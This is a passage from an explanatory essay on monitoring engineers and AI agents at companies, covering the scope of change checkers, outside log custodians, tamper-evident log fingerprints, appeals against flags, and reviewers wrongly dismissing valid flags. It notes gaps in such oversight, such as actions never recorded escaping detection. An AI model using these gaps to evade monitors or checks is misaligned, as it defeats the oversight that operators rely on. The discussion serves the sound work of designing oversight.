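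Despite its slogan, Anthropic's goal covers "critical AI development activities", which need not include everything staff write. A company could adopt a weaker form of the same idea by restricting the common checker to changes in model weights, training data, test results and the monitor's own settings, but it would miss some early warnings. In the Binance theft of October 2026, for example, an engineer's messages might have revealed the sham recruitment process weeks before the attackers emptied any wallets, but a record of system changes would not have. Reading every engineer's messages to find one such case would invade everyone else's privacy, and training staff to report suspicious approaches seems a better first step.

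Having an outsider hold the logs deals with misuse by their owner. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, November 2026) describes a commercial trial service in which Anthropic flags possible misuse, while customers keep the prompts and responses in their own cloud storage and investigate the alerts themselves. This shows that the body that detects a problem needn't hold the records. For staff monitoring, an outside custodian could hold the records and release only those connected with a particular flag, so that no manager could browse them. This arrangement slows investigations and creates another target for thieves, which is a serious risk when the records describe how to build a frontier model. A cheaper version leaves the records with the company and gives the outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's log. Any later alteration would change the fingerprint, so the outsider could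 prove tampering without having seen the contents, but could not detect actions that the company never recorded.

Staff also need a way to contest flags, because harmful actions are rare and most flags may be wrong. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention, and to contest the result, when a solely automated decision has serious consequences for them. The right applies to decisions, so it may not cover a flag that only prompts an investigation. A company could extend this protection to flags by showing the employee the evidence and letting her respond before the flag goes on her file.

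Appeals create a risk that reviewers will dismiss valid flags. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The person who decides an appeal should not be someone who took the action or ran the monitor, and should give a written reason that others can audit.

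At the online retailer, such a scheme could be small. The checker would examine changes to the live database, permissions and its own settings, including changes by the head of engineering, but not staff messages. It would hold any change it flagged and send it to a reviewer outside the engineering team. The company's auditor would keep the fingerprints of the log. The engineer could explain why her change was safe, but somebody else would need to make the case for an agent's change. If the reviewer accepts the engineer's explanation and releases her script, the reviewer should also release an identical script from the agent on the same evidence, even if nobody appeals on the agent's behalf.
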